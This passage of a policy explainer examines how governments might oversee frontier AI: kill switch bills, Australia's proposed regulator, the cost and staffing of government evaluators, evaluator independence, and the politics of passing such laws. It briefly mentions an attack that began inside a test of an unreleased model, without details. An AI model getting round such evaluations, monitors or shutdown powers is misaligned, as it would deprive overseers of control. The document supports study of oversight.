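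But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia announced its plans on 10 November, after the breach of its Medicare portal. Frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and adapt to updated standards. Piper Alderman reports that a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and that the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

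The Australian government has not set a start date for its proposal, or said which companies it would cover or whether the regulator could stop a model. Australia's main leverage is access to its market. A company might reasonably give an Australian evaluator the access it already gives METR, but it would be less likely to stop a training run in Texas to keep its Australian customers.

### Whether governments could use what they receive

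Officials can make little use of a power to block unsafe models if they cannot tell which ones are unsafe. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a rule requiring tests before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. Transformer puts CAISI's annual funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at a little under $90 million.

CAISI would spend its money quickly if the government placed evaluators inside AI companies. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic. Placing the same number in each of five leading companies would take 30 people and cost roughly $9 million a year, assuming $300,000 each, including overheads.

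If CAISI also tested each model for a one-in-1,000 failure, it would need 3,000 attempts per model. At $100 of computing power per attempt, that would cost $300,000 per model, or $6 million if the five companies each released four models a year. Staffing five offices and searching for this one kind of failure would use CAISI's entire $15 million.

The June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is more than six times the cost of the work in the example. But an authorisation only permits funding, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate law.

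The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research, industrial policy or parts of the AI Act other than the supervision of frontier models. The Commission has bought some of the missing expertise through a 2025 tender of about €9 million for help assessing risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Developers can reduce a tester's computing costs by giving it free use of their models, but the tester then depends on their generosity. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says that METR and Redwood used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's own agents. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he warns that only people with access to computing power will be able to do the research that holds developers to account. The British institute's access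 to national supercomputers gives it some independence, but it can run a closed model on them only if the developer hands over the weights.

Governments also pay much less than developers. US law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The Commission hired many of the AI Office's technology specialists as contract agents, whose pay in 2024 started at around €4,000 a month. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. Some people accept the lower pay because they think the work matters, but a regulator that depends on them will struggle to replace those who leave.

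Classified work also requires secure buildings and staff with security clearances. CAISI can draw on the NSA, and the British institute can draw on Britain's intelligence agencies. The EU has no comparable agency of its own because national security remains the responsibility of its member states. The AI Office could test whether a model finds ordinary software flaws, but it would need a member state's help to test the model against classified ones.

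### The case against binding powers

The Trump administration prefers voluntary safeguards. It opposes state laws, according to CSIS, out of concern that overregulation would chill AI development. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Tests and approvals take time, officials may get them wrong, and a rival country does not have to wait for them.

Industry groups also point to the cost of conflicting rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. It also has little bearing on these bills, because the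 FRONTIER Act as introduced covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a tiny part of the industry.

The administration's conduct weakens its argument. It has delayed or restricted models without published criteria, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of the current approach. A company may find an unwritten veto harder to plan for than a written one. The administration's best argument is that officials can quickly relax an informal arrangement if it proves mistaken.

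People who fear state power over models worry about the same discretion. A government that must approve every release could favour its political friends, or demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of approval. The contest among presidential advisers over Mythos and Fable suggests that the worry is plausible.

Anthropic's draft guards against this by requiring a judge's approval and limiting orders to a short list of dangers, but it also requires the government to prove a risk of harm greater than any disclosed AI incident has caused. Letting an order take effect immediately, but expire after two weeks unless a judge confirms it, would probably balance the two dangers better.

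Another fear is that evaluators will come to serve the companies they check. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, much as factories in Gujarat could choose their own pollution auditors. An evaluator with about five large developers as clients might lose a fifth of its income if one left.

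Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, defends a competitive market of verifiers in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that the technology moves faster than any law, and that verifiers should be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Such accountability works best for frequent, visible failures, because a verifier that overlooked a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would usually look as good as one that caught it.

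The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies to assess. But government testers can also lose their independence, since they rely on the companies' explanations and may hope to work for them later. The July FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence. This cheap safeguard would suit government testers equally well.

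Voluntary access can move faster than law. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls 93 days after its signing, while the FRONTIER Act has been before Congress since July. But companies and governments can withdraw voluntary access just as fast, as the British institute found in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

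Any federal law passed before 2029 will probably need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won Congress in November and, by Lau and colleagues' count, will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House to override a veto.

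In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this would be hard for a strong bill, but sees signs that whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress and kill switches might attract such majorities. Congress may therefore give officials more information, and perhaps a way to shut down AI systems in an emergency, well before it gives them a say in ordinary releases.
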